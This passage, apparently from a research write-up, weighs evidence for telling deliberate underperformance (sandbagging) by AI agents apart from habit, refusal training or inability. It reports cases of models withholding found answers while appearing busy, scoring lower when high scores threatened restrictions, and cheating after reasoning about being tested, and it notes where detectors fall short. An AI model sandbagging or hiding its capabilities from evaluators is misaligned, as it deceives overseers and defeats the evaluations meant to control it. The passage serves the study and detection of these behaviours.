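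Researchers made the model underperform through prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and each method produced a different internal signal. A detector built on one of these signals might therefore miss a model that sandbags for other reasons. There is no evidence yet of a single internal marker of intent.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) found that sandbagging came with weaker connections within groups of attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between positions in the text. Before using this pattern to classify early stops, researchers would have to check that it is absent from models that merely quit out of habit. Outside evaluators often couldn't use such methods. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that its techniques need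 access to the model's weights, and that ordinary fine-tuning already works for anyone with that access.

Another way to detect deliberate underperformance uses only the model's answers. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 questions right. A score of ten would suggest that it knew many of the answers and avoided them. Psychologists use this principle to detect people who exaggerate memory problems. But in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%.

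This test doesn't carry over to early stops, because an agent that gives up scores zero whether or not it knows the answer. The closest equivalent is an agent that finds the answer and withholds it. In one of METR's prompted runs in MALT, the model had found the answer, and its reasoning describes a plan to look busy without submitting it. Inability can't explain such a run, and a habit of stopping is very unlikely to explain it.

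### Weighing the observations

An observation helps identify a cause only if it is more likely under that cause than under the others. Suppose an evaluator initially considers refusal training nine times as likely as sandbagging to explain a set of early stops. An observation that is twice as likely under sandbagging as under refusal training reduces the ratio to 4.5 to 1, so refusal training is still the more likely explanation.

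If an agent stops only on sensitive topics, a general habit of giving up is unlikely to be the cause. But refusal training can produce the same pattern as sandbagging, and the agent may also know less about a specialised subject such as virology. Changing the stated consequences of a high score can help separate these explanations. A model that stops because of refusal training should respond mainly to how harmful the task seems, while a sandbagging model should respond to what will happen if it does well. *Systematic Sandbagging Evaluations on Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a course project on a 2024 model, reports accuracy of 18% to 24% under the strongest triggers, which involved restrictions on the model's autonomy or abilities. Accuracy was 96% to 97% when the stated consequence was an improvement in its abilities.

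An agent that continues and succeeds after simple encouragement was clearly able to do the task. The best explanation is a habit of giving up, but the result is only weak evidence against deliberate underperformance, because a sandbagging model might also start trying once it sees that the evaluator has noticed. If encouragement doesn't help, that proves little, since Cedar gained less from prompting than some harmless models did.

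A model that stops because it can't do a task should still stop when the evaluator rewords the task without changing it. Refusals often depend on particular words, so replacing "exploit the server" with a neutral description may remove them. A sandbagging model should keep stopping as long as it recognizes the task's purpose. But Oak's behavior depended on the number of spaces in a tool description, so a change after rewording doesn't rule out sandbagging.

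A model's reasoning about being tested is weak evidence that it is deliberately underperforming. GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned this way and cheated to score higher. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* also shows how easily evaluators can read too much into such reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, withdrew its view that a correlation was clear evidence that GPT-5 avoided deception because it recognised a test. An explicit plan to score low is much stronger evidence, unless someone told the model to make one.

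The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence, not measured probabilities.

| Observation | Intent | Habit | Refusal training | Inability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops only on sensitive topics | For | Strongly against | Strongly for | Against, unless it lacks specialist knowledge |
| Continues and succeeds when encouraged | Slightly against | Strongly for | Slightly against | Strongly against |
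| Stops however the task is worded | Neutral | Slightly for | Against | For |
| Reasons about being tested | Slightly for | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Stops more often when a high score would lead to restrictions | Strongly for | Against | Slightly against | Strongly against |
| Finds the answer but withholds it | Strongly for | Against | For, if the answer is sensitive | Strongly against |
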